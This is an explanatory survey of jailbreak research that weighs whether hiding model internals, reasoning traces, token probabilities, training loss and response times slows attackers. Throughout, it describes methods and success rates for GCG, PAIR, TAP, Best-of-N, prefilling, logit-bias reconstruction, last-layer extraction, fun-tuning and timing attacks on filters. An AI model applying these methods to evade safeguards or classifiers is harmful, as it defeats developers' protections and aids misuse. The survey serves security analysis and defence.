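# Hiding how a language model works as a defence against jailbreaks: reasons, methods and evidence

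## Jailbreaks, and what a deployed model reveals about itself

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer has tried to make it refuse. Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or malware, and add further checks. Users and researchers keep finding ways past both the training and the checks. Developers respond partly by strengthening the checks and partly by telling users less about how the system works, on the theory that attackers learn from whatever it reveals. Telling users less is a form of withholding, which means leaving information about the system, or the usable part of a dangerous answer, out of what the user receives.

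### What attackers want

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places jailbreaks under "misuse enablement" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because the attacker wants to get round restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. The attacker is an ordinary user of the system, unlike in attacks where a third party plants instructions in a web page for someone else's model to read.

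Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, give a formal version. Treat the safety-trained model as a function $M_a$ that turns prompts into responses, and take a harmful prompt $P_{harm}$ that the model would normally refuse. The attacker rewrites it with some transformation $T$, so that the prompt actually sent is $P_j = T(P_{harm})$, and gets back the response $R = M_a(P_j)$. The jailbreak succeeds if

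$$Judge(R, P_{harm}) = true,$$

where the judge checks whether the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge looks at the original and ignores the rewritten prompt, because the rewriting may have changed the wording beyond recognition. On this definition it isn't enough that the model fails to refuse. A rambling or useless reply to a cleverly disguised question counts as a failure.

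Xu and colleagues also assume that attackers want to put in little effort and to reuse what they find across requests and models. The most valuable find is therefore a universal jailbreak, one that works on many forbidden requests. Secrecy would still hinder such attackers if it made jailbreaks much harder to find, even if every jailbreak remained possible.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a software firm runs a support assistant built on a commercial model, and a user asks it how a particular computer worm spreads. A network administrator might well need to know, but so might somebody writing a worm.

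The firm's software places a system prompt before the user's question. This prompt contains the developer's instructions on the assistant's job and tone, and sometimes on what to avoid. The model receives the instructions and the question through the same channel, and NIST traces many of the weaknesses of such applications to this lack of separation. The firm could display its system prompt, but a chat window normally shows only the conversation. System prompts can be commercial secrets and can matter for security, so some attackers try to extract them.

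An input classifier may then examine the message. It is a type of safety classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A fully open system could show the user the classifier's score, the threshold for blocking and the words that triggered the block. Customers of Anthropic, a large provider, get much less information. According to *Refusals and fallback*, part of the documentation for Anthropic's API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model and receives its outputs), a blocked request returns a policy category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. Both can be empty, and neither contains a score. In some categories, Anthropic also charges for requests that its classifiers block before any output, which it says is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around them. Customers can have a blocked request passed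 automatically to another model, and the response names the model that answered, but Anthropic does not publish its default routing for each model.

If the question about the worm passes, it goes to the main model, whose own training to refuse is a further defence. Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. In this step-by-step text, the model restates the problem, tries approaches and checks results. For a borderline question, the trace could include the model's reasoning about whether to answer at all, so it may be the most revealing thing the system produces.

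Customers now see far less of a model's reasoning than they once did. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking and that the Claude 4 models return a summary. By November 2026, Anthropic's newer models returned no readable reasoning by default. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's API documentation, explains that customers can still ask for a summary, written by a different model, but that no setting returns the raw text. Anthropic says that summarising prevents misuse, and that leaving the text out altogether lets the answer start to arrive sooner. On several models, a prompt that asks for the internal reasoning as part of the answer may be refused.

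Similarly, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* states that the company's hosted models will not offer the raw chain of thought "for the time being". The guide exists because gpt-oss is an open-weight model. Anyone can download its weights (the numbers fixed by training), run it on their own machines and read everything it writes.

A customer can learn some facts about a model's hidden reasoning without being able to read it. Anthropic sends the customer an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software returns on later turns so that the model can continue from it. Anthropic also bills for the full reasoning rather than the summary, so a customer can estimate the length of the hidden reasoning by comparing the bill with the visible text. An unintended source of information like this is called a side channel.

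The model then writes its answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a token probability for every candidate and picks one. An API can return these probabilities with the text or withhold them. It can also give customers more or less control over how the model picks, for example through the "temperature", which sets how random the choice is. NIST treats both as part of how much access an attacker has. Anthropic has recently been giving customers less of this control too. Its newer models accept only the default temperature and reject "prefilled" answers, in which the customer writes the opening words and the model continues.

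An output classifier may check an answer before the user sees it or while it streams onto the screen. If the classifier blocks a streaming answer partway through, the user is left with a fragment. Anthropic tells customers to discard such fragments, but an attacker has no reason to do so and can see how far the answer got before the block. NIST warns more generally that attackers can target classifiers directly, and that classifiers may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard.

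### Two kinds of operational detail

"Operational detail" can mean two things in this exchange. It can mean how the system works, including what the system prompt contains, whether a classifier or the model itself refused, how close the question came to the threshold, and what the model reasoned before responding. It can also mean the usable steps in a dangerous answer, in this case the code and commands that would turn a general account of the worm into a working copy.

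A developer can withhold the usable steps while revealing how the system works, or do the reverse. An assistant could explain exactly which rule it applied and still supply no code. It could also refuse without explanation, then hand over the code when the request is phrased slightly differently. The attacker wants the steps, and knowledge of the system is a means of getting them. That knowledge is the main subject here. Leaving only the usable steps out of an answer is a separate technique with its own problems.

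### How much the attacker can see

Security researchers classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, which Xu and colleagues list as its parameters, architecture and gradients. Gradients show how a small change to the input would shift the output, so the attacker can calculate improvements to a prompt instead of guessing. NIST also includes knowledge of the training data, and it classes adaptive attackers, who know how a defence works and design their attacks against it, as white-box. A black-box attacker sees only what the system returns, but can still send prompts, read the answers and refusals, and try again. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters.

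NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface open to any user. The reason to also study white-box attacks is that they test a system against the strongest adversary it could face.

Withholding information about a model is meant to limit attackers to black-box access, but the amount this access reveals varies. An attacker who receives token probabilities with every answer knows much more than one who receives only text, though neither has seen the weights. In their survey, Xu and colleagues say that attacks exploiting exposed diagnostics, such as output probabilities or classifier scores, do well because this informative feedback makes the search for a working prompt efficient.

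The same survey also gives reasons to expect this defence to have limits. Of the 34 attack methods it compares, 28 need no access to the target's internals. About ten use no feedback from the target at all, so removing signals from its output can do little to stop them. Attackers can also get around the restriction by developing a prompt on an open-weight model, where they have white-box access, and then trying it on a closed one. NIST notes that some attacks transfer between models in this way.

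### Kerckhoffs's principle and security through obscurity

The debate over whether hiding a design protects it is older than computers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and, in the translation given in Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (2023), "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Kerckhoffs's principle now means, more generally, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a secret key is known. Petitcolas concludes from the second and third rules that every secret is a potential source of breakage, so a designer should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

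In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon built the same idea into the theory of ciphers. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, he assumed that the enemy "knows the system being used", an assumption now called Shannon's maxim. He expected readers to object that real codebreakers often don't know the system, and replied that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run because the enemy will eventually discover the system.

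The other reply was mathematical, that a codebreaker's uncertainty about which of several types of cipher produced a message can count as part of the key. This may add little. If three ciphers are equally likely, not knowing which is in use adds about 1.6 bits of uncertainty (the logarithm of 3 to base 2). The key of a simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! possible values, or about 88 bits. Even that cipher is easy to break by other means, but the comparison shows why cryptographers put their effort into the key. An entirely new design gives the enemy more trouble at first, but Shannon answered that its owner must still expect the enemy to learn it eventually.

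Security through obscurity means relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works. Cryptographers objected to this, and computer security took up their objection. Shostack's *Friday Star Wars* quotes the principle of "open design" from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. Under this principle, protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole mechanism, and outsiders can then review the mechanism without weakening it.

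None of this obliges anyone to publish a design. Petitcolas points out that Kerckhoffs asked designers to treat the method as public while they create it, which still lets them keep it private afterwards. The security researcher Steven Bellovin, quoted in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, sees nothing wrong with secrecy as "another hurdle" once the design is sound without it. He gives the example of the German Enigma machine, which took British codebreakers longer to break because they did not know how the keyboard connected to the rotors. He still warns against relying on this kind of secrecy.

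This tradition is hard to apply to language models. The owner of a cipher can change the key after a suspected leak, but a chatbot has no obvious equivalent. Any of a great many users can probe the same model and classifiers, and producing new weights takes more training. There is also no proof that the system would be secure if everything about it were public. NIST observes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the information-theoretic security proofs that some cryptography has, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. Since nobody can show that the underlying design is sound, it is hard to say that secrecy is only an extra layer of protection.

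NIST suggests withholding information as one mitigation. It says that returning fewer details with each output can weaken some attacks and that limiting public information may make attacks harder, though both may interfere with legitimate uses. How well withholding works has to be tested, and the results may differ for system prompts, reasoning traces and token probabilities. Removing any of these could stop attacks, make them require more effort, or only make the system's weaknesses harder to see.

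## How attackers use a model's responses to improve a jailbreak

Jailbreak attacks vary widely in how much information they use from the model. Some use the model's internals to calculate every step, while others are fixed texts that anyone can copy. All of them rely on gaps in the model's safety training.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual explanation, which traces jailbreaks to two features of how developers build models. A model first learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection (pretraining). It then learns to follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

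These aims can conflict, which Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. An attacker can word a request so that refusing would go against the model's other training. In one of their tests, the prompt told the model to start its answer with an agreeable phrase. Refusals rarely follow such phrases in ordinary text, so the model tends to go on to answer. The prompt worked on 22% of harmful requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting.

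Wei and colleagues call the other cause mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. They used Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read requests written this way, but the more capable GPT-4 could, and it answered about a third of the harmful ones. They conclude that making models larger will not by itself close the gaps, because safety training also has to cover each new ability.

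The researchers tried about 30 methods on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. The best single method succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude v1.3. An attacker who could try 28 methods and use whichever worked would have succeeded on every request with both models. Claude refused all the role-play jailbreaks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other methods still worked on it.

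The evidence for the two causes is indirect. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so they designed attacks based on the theory and tested whether they worked. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the theory a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually, on the assumption that the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

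If the theory is right, secrecy can't close these gaps, and its value depends on how attackers find them.

### Searching for a gap

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most attacks that adapt to the target follow the same loop, which they used to test twelve published defences. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the model's responses, selects the most promising inputs, and updates the method for proposing new ones. The attacker may be a program or a person. Nasr and colleagues observe that expert humans still find jailbreaks where automated methods fail.

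A combination lock shows why the scoring step matters. Suppose the lock has four dials with ten digits each. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, somebody can solve the dials one at a time, in at most $4 \times 10 = 40$ tries. If the lock only opens or stays shut, there may be no better method than trying the $10^4 = 10{,}000$ combinations one by one. A fifth dial would add ten tries in the first case and multiply the number of combinations by ten in the second. A developer who withholds feedback is trying to remove the clicks.

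The defence is weaker for a model than for this lock, partly because many different inputs may jailbreak a model. If 100 of the lock's 10,000 combinations opened it, instead of just one, random guessing would take about 100 tries on average, and the clicks would save much less work. The developer also can't easily hide a successful attack from an attacker who can recognise the forbidden answer, because the attack only succeeds if the attacker receives that answer.

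### Attacks ranked by the information they need

The attacks that need the most information are white-box attacks that use gradients. The best known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model is likely to begin with an agreeable opening. The score to be minimised is

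$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}),$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ is the desired opening, $H$ tokens long. The score falls as that opening becomes more probable. It therefore registers progress even while the model is still refusing, much like the clicks of the dials, and the gradient suggests which tokens to change next.

Zou and colleagues found universal jailbreaks this way. They optimised a single string on 25 harmful requests, and it then worked on 98 of 100 new ones with Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, and on 84 of 100 with Llama-2. However, the search takes many queries, which Nasr and colleagues put at 500 rounds of 512 for a string of 20 tokens. They also consider current gradient attacks unreliable, because small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably.

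An attacker without the weights can still compute a similar score if the API returns token probabilities, though not the gradient.

The next group of attacks uses only the text of the replies. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, PAIR. One language model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a separate judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. The attacking model then reads the reply and the verdict and writes a new prompt. The target doesn't have to reveal a score, because the attacker produces one from the reply.

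PAIR sent at most 90 queries for each harmful request. It succeeded on 48% of requests with GPT-4, after an average of 24 queries, and on 73% with Gemini Pro, but on at most 4% with Llama-2 and two early Claude models. GCG used about 256,000 queries per request on the models it could be applied to. PAIR needed far fewer queries and much less information because it starts from readable prompts built on familiar kinds of persuasion, whereas GCG has to assemble a string from arbitrary tokens. An attack that uses more information therefore doesn't necessarily take fewer queries.

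PAIR also seems to benefit less from the replies than its design suggests. Chao and colleagues found that it was most likely to succeed on the first or second query of a conversation, with diminishing returns after that. They therefore ran 30 conversations of up to three queries each instead of a few long ones, and most of the benefit came from trying many starting points.

In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) improved on PAIR with a method called TAP. At each step, TAP writes several variations of the prompt, discards any that have drifted off topic, sends the rest, and continues from those whose replies score highest. In their tests with GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests using about 29 queries, compared with 60% and about 40 queries for PAIR. They argue that black-box attacks like TAP show that keeping a model's details secret "does not prevent attacks".

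That conclusion holds for the weights and architecture of the models they tested, but it is weaker evidence about withholding feedback, because TAP could read every reply in full. In a further experiment that bears more directly on feedback, they replaced the judge's ten-point score with a plain yes or no. The success rate on GPT-4 Turbo went from 84% to 86%, with about the same number of queries. The finer score had not helped, although the attacking model could still learn from the text of the refusals. The judge's accuracy mattered far more. When they used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge instead of GPT-4, success fell to 4%, because the weaker judge kept marking attempts as successful too early, which ended the search.

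Other attacks search with nothing more than the knowledge of whether the target refused.

Best-of-N uses even less information from the model's replies. The attacker repeatedly sends the same request with random changes to its spelling and capitalisation, and stops when one version works. Failed replies don't affect the next attempt. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested the attack on 159 harmful requests and counted any reply with relevant harmful information as a success, even if it was incomplete. With up to 10,000 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 tries, it succeeded on 50% with GPT-4o, at a cost of $9, and 41% with Claude.

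Repetition works because the models' outputs are partly random. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

A request that gets through 1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries. When Hughes and colleagues sent their successful prompts again, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so luck does play a large part.

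Requests differ in $p$, so the easy ones succeed early and progress then slows. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve $-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. ASR is the attack success rate, here the share of requests for which the attack obtains the forbidden result. From the first 1,000 tries, they could predict the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of about 4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law like this one, so predictions for much larger numbers of tries are uncertain.

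Fixed templates need no feedback. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 prepared prompts once each to seven small open-weight models. An automated judge rated 62% of the replies to encoded or otherwise disguised requests as at least partly harmful, compared with 53% for requests framed as hypothetical, 14% for role-play and 8% for undisguised requests. This is roughly what we would expect from mismatched generalisation if safety training now covers well-known role-play prompts better than unusual encodings. But the judge rated only 7% of the replies to disguised requests as fully harmful. Nobody has yet validated the judge against human ratings, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm.

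### The same attacks on later models

Most of these success rates come from models that are several generations old. A more recent survey by Xu and colleagues compares 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025. The table shows five of the attacks on four of the models. LLM-Adaptive uses token probabilities, CodeAttacker presents the request as a programming task, and Flip rearranges its text. The last column gives the average number of tokens each attack used on Llama-3-8B, including tokens used by any helper models.

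| Attack | What it uses from the target | GPT-3.5 Turbo | DeepSeek-V3 | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Token probabilities | 95% | 99% | 0% | 5% | 444,005 |
| PAIR | Text of replies | 67.5% | 54% | 16.5% | 14% | 74,162 |
| Best-of-N | Whether a try worked | 42.5% | 38% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 28,781 |
| Flip | Nothing | 62% | 80.5% | 0% | 26.5% | 2,406 |
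| CodeAttacker | Nothing | 49.5% | 56% | 33% | 40% | 889 |

Some developers had clearly made progress, but others had not. Averaged over all 13 attacks, the success rate was 59% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 17% on o1-mini and 23% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was about 62% on the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. The low figures for Best-of-N don't contradict those of Hughes and colleagues, because 29,000 tokens allow far fewer than 10,000 tries.

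LLM-Adaptive succeeded at least 91% of the time on all five open-weight models and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but at most 5% of the time on the other four closed models. Hiding probabilities from the attacker could explain this difference. Xu and colleagues credit better safety training and testing, and most of those four models also resisted the other attacks better. Their comparison can't separate the two explanations because they didn't test the same model with and without access to its probabilities.

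CodeAttacker's results are a bigger problem for a developer who relies on withholding information. It uses no feedback and costs the least, yet it succeeded more often than the other four attacks on both o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ReNeLLM, a black-box method that rewrites the request and hides it inside an innocent-looking task, had the highest success rate of all 13 attacks on Claude, at 79.5%. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

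### What removing feedback can achieve

The argument for withholding a signal from attackers is that they must then either make more attempts or switch to a method that doesn't need it. More attempts cost more money and give the developer more chances to notice the attack. Anthropic adds to that cost by charging for some blocked requests.

The experiments give reasons to expect a smaller effect than the enormous one that the lock analogy suggests is possible. PAIR gained little from long conversations, and TAP did just as well without graded scores. But both experiments kept the text of the replies, so they don't show how well these attacks would work against a system that returned only a bare refusal.

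The larger problem is that attackers can develop a jailbreak on one model and use it on another. Zou and colleagues did this with GCG, optimising several strings on open-weight models and sending them to closed ones. At least one string worked for 87% of harmful requests with GPT-3.5, 66% with PaLM-2, 48% with Claude 1 and 47% with GPT-4, but only 2% with Claude 2. Without any string, GPT-3.5 answered 2% of the requests and GPT-4 answered 8%.

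They suggest the strings may have carried over so well to the GPT models because one of the practice models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. If they are right, outsiders can use a closed model's ordinary answers to build a better copy to practise on, even when the closed model's developer withholds every diagnostic signal.

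GCG strings transferred much less in later tests. Mehrotra and colleagues took 50 that worked on Vicuna and found that 4 worked on GPT-3.5 and none on GPT-4. They suggest that developers may have updated their models against GCG, and that meaningless strings transfer less well than readable prompts. Of 49 TAP prompts that worked on Vicuna, 20 also worked on GPT-4o, 7 on GPT-4 and 4 on Claude 3 Opus. In more recent tests by Xu and colleagues, average transfer success rates ranged from 4% to 43%, depending on the attack, but all the targets were open-weight models. Attackers therefore can't rely on transfer, and its success depends largely on the target model.

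An attacker can also combine a prepared prompt with a search on the target. Hughes and colleagues added Best-of-N to many-shot jailbreaking, which uses a long prompt filled with examples of compliant answers. This cut the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274, even though the attacker still learned only whether each try had worked.

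## Token probabilities, training loss and response times

Some APIs return numbers that an attacker can use to tell how close a failed attempt came to working. OpenAI and Google have restricted several of these numbers since 2023, but attackers have often found other ways to get similar information.

### Probabilities as a score

Before a model picks its next token, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

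$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. APIs that return token probabilities usually give their logarithms, and only for the most likely few tokens. A related setting called logit bias lets the customer add a number to the logit of any chosen token. A large negative bias bans the token, and a large positive one forces the model to use it.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its reply to a harmful request with an agreeable word, and a small change to the prompt doubles that chance. The visible reply will almost certainly be a refusal both times. An attacker who sees only text would need tens of thousands of tries to notice the improvement, but one who sees log probabilities would need only one query with the changed prompt to see that the word's log probability had risen from −9.2 to −8.5.

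*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) combined a handwritten prompt with a random search, which kept any change that made the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. On 50 harmful requests to GPT-4 Turbo, the prompt alone succeeded 28% of the time. Adding the search, which could also start from strings that had worked on easier requests, raised this to 96%. With GPT-4o, the search raised the success rate of a prompt tailored to the model from 72% to 100%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the prompt alone worked every time. This is probably the attack that Xu and colleagues call LLM-Adaptive in their survey, where it almost always failed on newer closed models.

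OpenAI's probabilities also varied when the researchers sent the same query 1,000 times with fixed settings. Because of this noise, the search sometimes kept a change that hadn't helped, which made it less efficient but didn't stop it.

Anthropic's API returned no probabilities, so the researchers couldn't run the search on Claude. They first tried strings they had found using GPT-4. These worked on 96% to 100% of requests with Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on none with Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. They then used prefilling, which let them write the agreeable opening of the reply themselves instead of searching for a prompt that would produce it. This succeeded on every request with every Claude model they tested, although the automated judge wrongly counted some replies from Claude 2.1 as harmful. Withholding probabilities may have protected Claude 2.1 and Claude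 3 Opus from the search, but prefilling made the search unnecessary. Anthropic later removed prefilling, which also affects customers who used it for harmless purposes such as fixing an answer's format.

An attacker who wants the model to produce one exact text needs more information. The score is then the probability of the whole text, which depends on every token in it, and most of those tokens won't be among the few that the API reports. Customers could once get this score directly by submitting the text as part of the prompt, but OpenAI stopped returning probabilities for prompt tokens around September 2023. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, reconstructed it at a higher cost. They used logit bias to push the token they wanted into the top five, read off its inflated probability, and corrected for the bias $b$:

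$$p_{true} = \frac{p_{biased}}{e^{b}(1-p_{biased}) + p_{biased}}.$$

A bias of 9.2, for example, multiplies a token's odds by about 10,000. If the API then reports a probability of 50%, the token's probability without the bias is about 1 in 10,000.

With this score, they got a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to produce 80% of 574 harmful texts word for word, spending at most 10 cents on each. Raising the limit to 20 cents increased this to 86%. About 28% of the texts needed no search, because the model tended to keep repeating text that the prompt repeated. In their tests on open-weight models, GCG strings transferred from another model never produced the exact text.

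The attackers used a similar search against OpenAI's moderation service, a safety classifier that returned a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds above which it flagged a text, but this made little difference because the attackers could look for a string that lowered the total score. After 2,000 requests, they had one string that got 99% of 554 harmful texts through unflagged, although about a third would have passed without it.

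### Extracting a model's last layer

Probabilities and logit bias together also exposed part of the models themselves. The last step in a typical language model is a matrix multiplication. The earlier layers turn a prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$, and the last layer $W$ converts these into a logit for each token:

$$z = W\,g(p).$$

The hidden dimension $h$ is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, so the logits can't all vary independently.

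Consider a toy model with three tokens and a hidden dimension of two:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = \begin{pmatrix} g_1 \\ g_2 \\ g_1+g_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Anyone who collects a few outputs can see that the third logit is always the sum of the first two. From this they can tell that the model has only two hidden numbers, and they learn something about how the last layer combines them.

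For a real model, the attacker sends $n$ different prompts and puts the logits from each in a column of a matrix $Q$. This matrix equals $WH$, where $H$ contains the hidden numbers for each prompt. The rank of $Q$, which is the number of columns that are not combinations of earlier columns, grows with each new prompt until it reaches the hidden dimension $h$. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this on six open-weight models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For five of the models, their estimate of the hidden dimension was within 1 of the true value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

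The attacker then factorises $Q$ using the singular value decomposition, which yields $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. This product is the last layer in an unknown coordinate system.

The APIs returned log probabilities for only a few tokens, so Carlini and colleagues first had to reconstruct the logits. They added a bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a reference token $R$. If $y$ stands for the returned log probabilities, then

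$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B,$$

because the softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit. OpenAI let them try this on five of its models. They extracted the last layer of the first two and estimated what it would cost for the other three.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
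| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) discovered the same method independently. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000. Their measurements gave a figure between 4,600 and 4,650, so the estimate is partly a guess. They chose 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and because faulty outputs would inflate the result.

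The stolen layer is of little direct use for jailbreaks. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. But the layer could let other attacks use fewer API calls. Finlayson and colleagues calculate that, for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, an attacker who has already mapped the possible outputs could reconstruct a full set of probabilities with about 800 API calls instead of 25,000.

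### What the API changes stopped

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. In March 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the probabilities it returns. This change seems to have been aimed at model theft, but it also made one kind of jailbreak search harder, because it disabled the method that Hayase and colleagues had used to find harmful prompts.

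An attacker can still work out a token's logit by raising the token's bias until the model picks it, because the bias required reveals the logit. The best version of this attack that Carlini and colleagues found took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times the 0.25 needed when they could see probabilities. Hayase and colleagues say that their attack was still possible in May 2024 but would have been much more expensive.

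The change did even less against the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which needed the probability of only one word. They could usually get that word into the top 20 by wording the prompt carefully, without adding any bias. The version of GPT-4o on which they reached a 100% success rate came out in May 2024, two months after OpenAI's change.

Customers kept both features but could no longer look up the probability of a token that wasn't among the most likely. Removing logit bias would have been more effective, since Finlayson and colleagues know of no way to recover full probabilities without it, but customers use logit bias to block unwanted words and control the form of an answer. Carlini and colleagues discuss other options, including adding noise to the outputs and limiting the number of queries with logit bias for each prompt. Noise could make the outputs less useful. Enforcing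 the limit against people with several accounts would require the provider to pool all users' queries, which creates privacy risks.

Finlayson and colleagues preferred to leave the signals in place because outsiders can use the same measurements to detect when a provider has quietly changed a model or is selling somebody else's open-weight model as its own. They concluded that these benefits outweigh the harms to providers, but they were mainly considering the loss of commercial secrets. The balance could be different for jailbreaks.

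### Training loss as a substitute

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples. The customer uploads prompts with the desired answers, and the provider reports the training loss, which is higher when the model assigns those answers a lower probability. GCG minimises essentially the same score.

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could use fine-tuning just to obtain the training loss. The learning rate controls how much each example changes the model. If it is close to zero, the model barely changes, so the loss shows how likely the original model was to give an answer the attacker chose. Google's Gemini API shuffled the examples before reporting their losses, but the researchers found a way to recover the approximate order.

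The researchers used the method for prompt injection, which means planting instructions for somebody else's model to follow. In principle, it could guide any attack that needs a loss value, including a jailbreak. They tested 40 injections in three forms: unmodified, with random changes, and with changes guided by the loss. The success rates were 28%, 44% and 65% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 43%, 61% and 82% on Gemini 1.0 Pro. Guidance from the loss therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement, and the rest came from trying many variations.

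Google charged nothing for fine-tuning at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10, but each injection took 90 fine-tuning jobs, or about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The signal also made little difference on a newer model. When the researchers sent the injections developed on 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89% of those guided by the signal worked, compared with 86% of those with random changes.

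Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024. In April 2025, Google set a minimum learning rate so that customers could no longer fine-tune the model while leaving it almost unchanged. It also set a minimum batch size of four so that they could no longer match a loss to a single example. OpenAI had introduced a minimum learning rate around January 2025, but the researchers don't know why.

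These limits also affect honest developers, because low learning rates can make training more stable. Labunets and colleagues therefore doubted that restricting the settings would be a general solution. They ran their experiments before Google introduced its limits, so the results don't show whether an adapted attack would still succeed.

### Inferring hidden filters from response times

Response time is a side channel even if the API returns only text. In *MasterKey*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) used it to study Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which gave only generic refusals. They had tried 85 known jailbreak prompts, which succeeded in 21% of attempts with GPT-3.5 and 7% with GPT-4, but in less than 1% with Bard and Bing Chat. They suspected that the last two had additional filters.

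A language model takes longer to write a longer answer. The researchers borrowed an idea from web security, where attackers can learn about a hidden database by timing its responses. They asked a harmless and a harmful question in the same message and varied the order.

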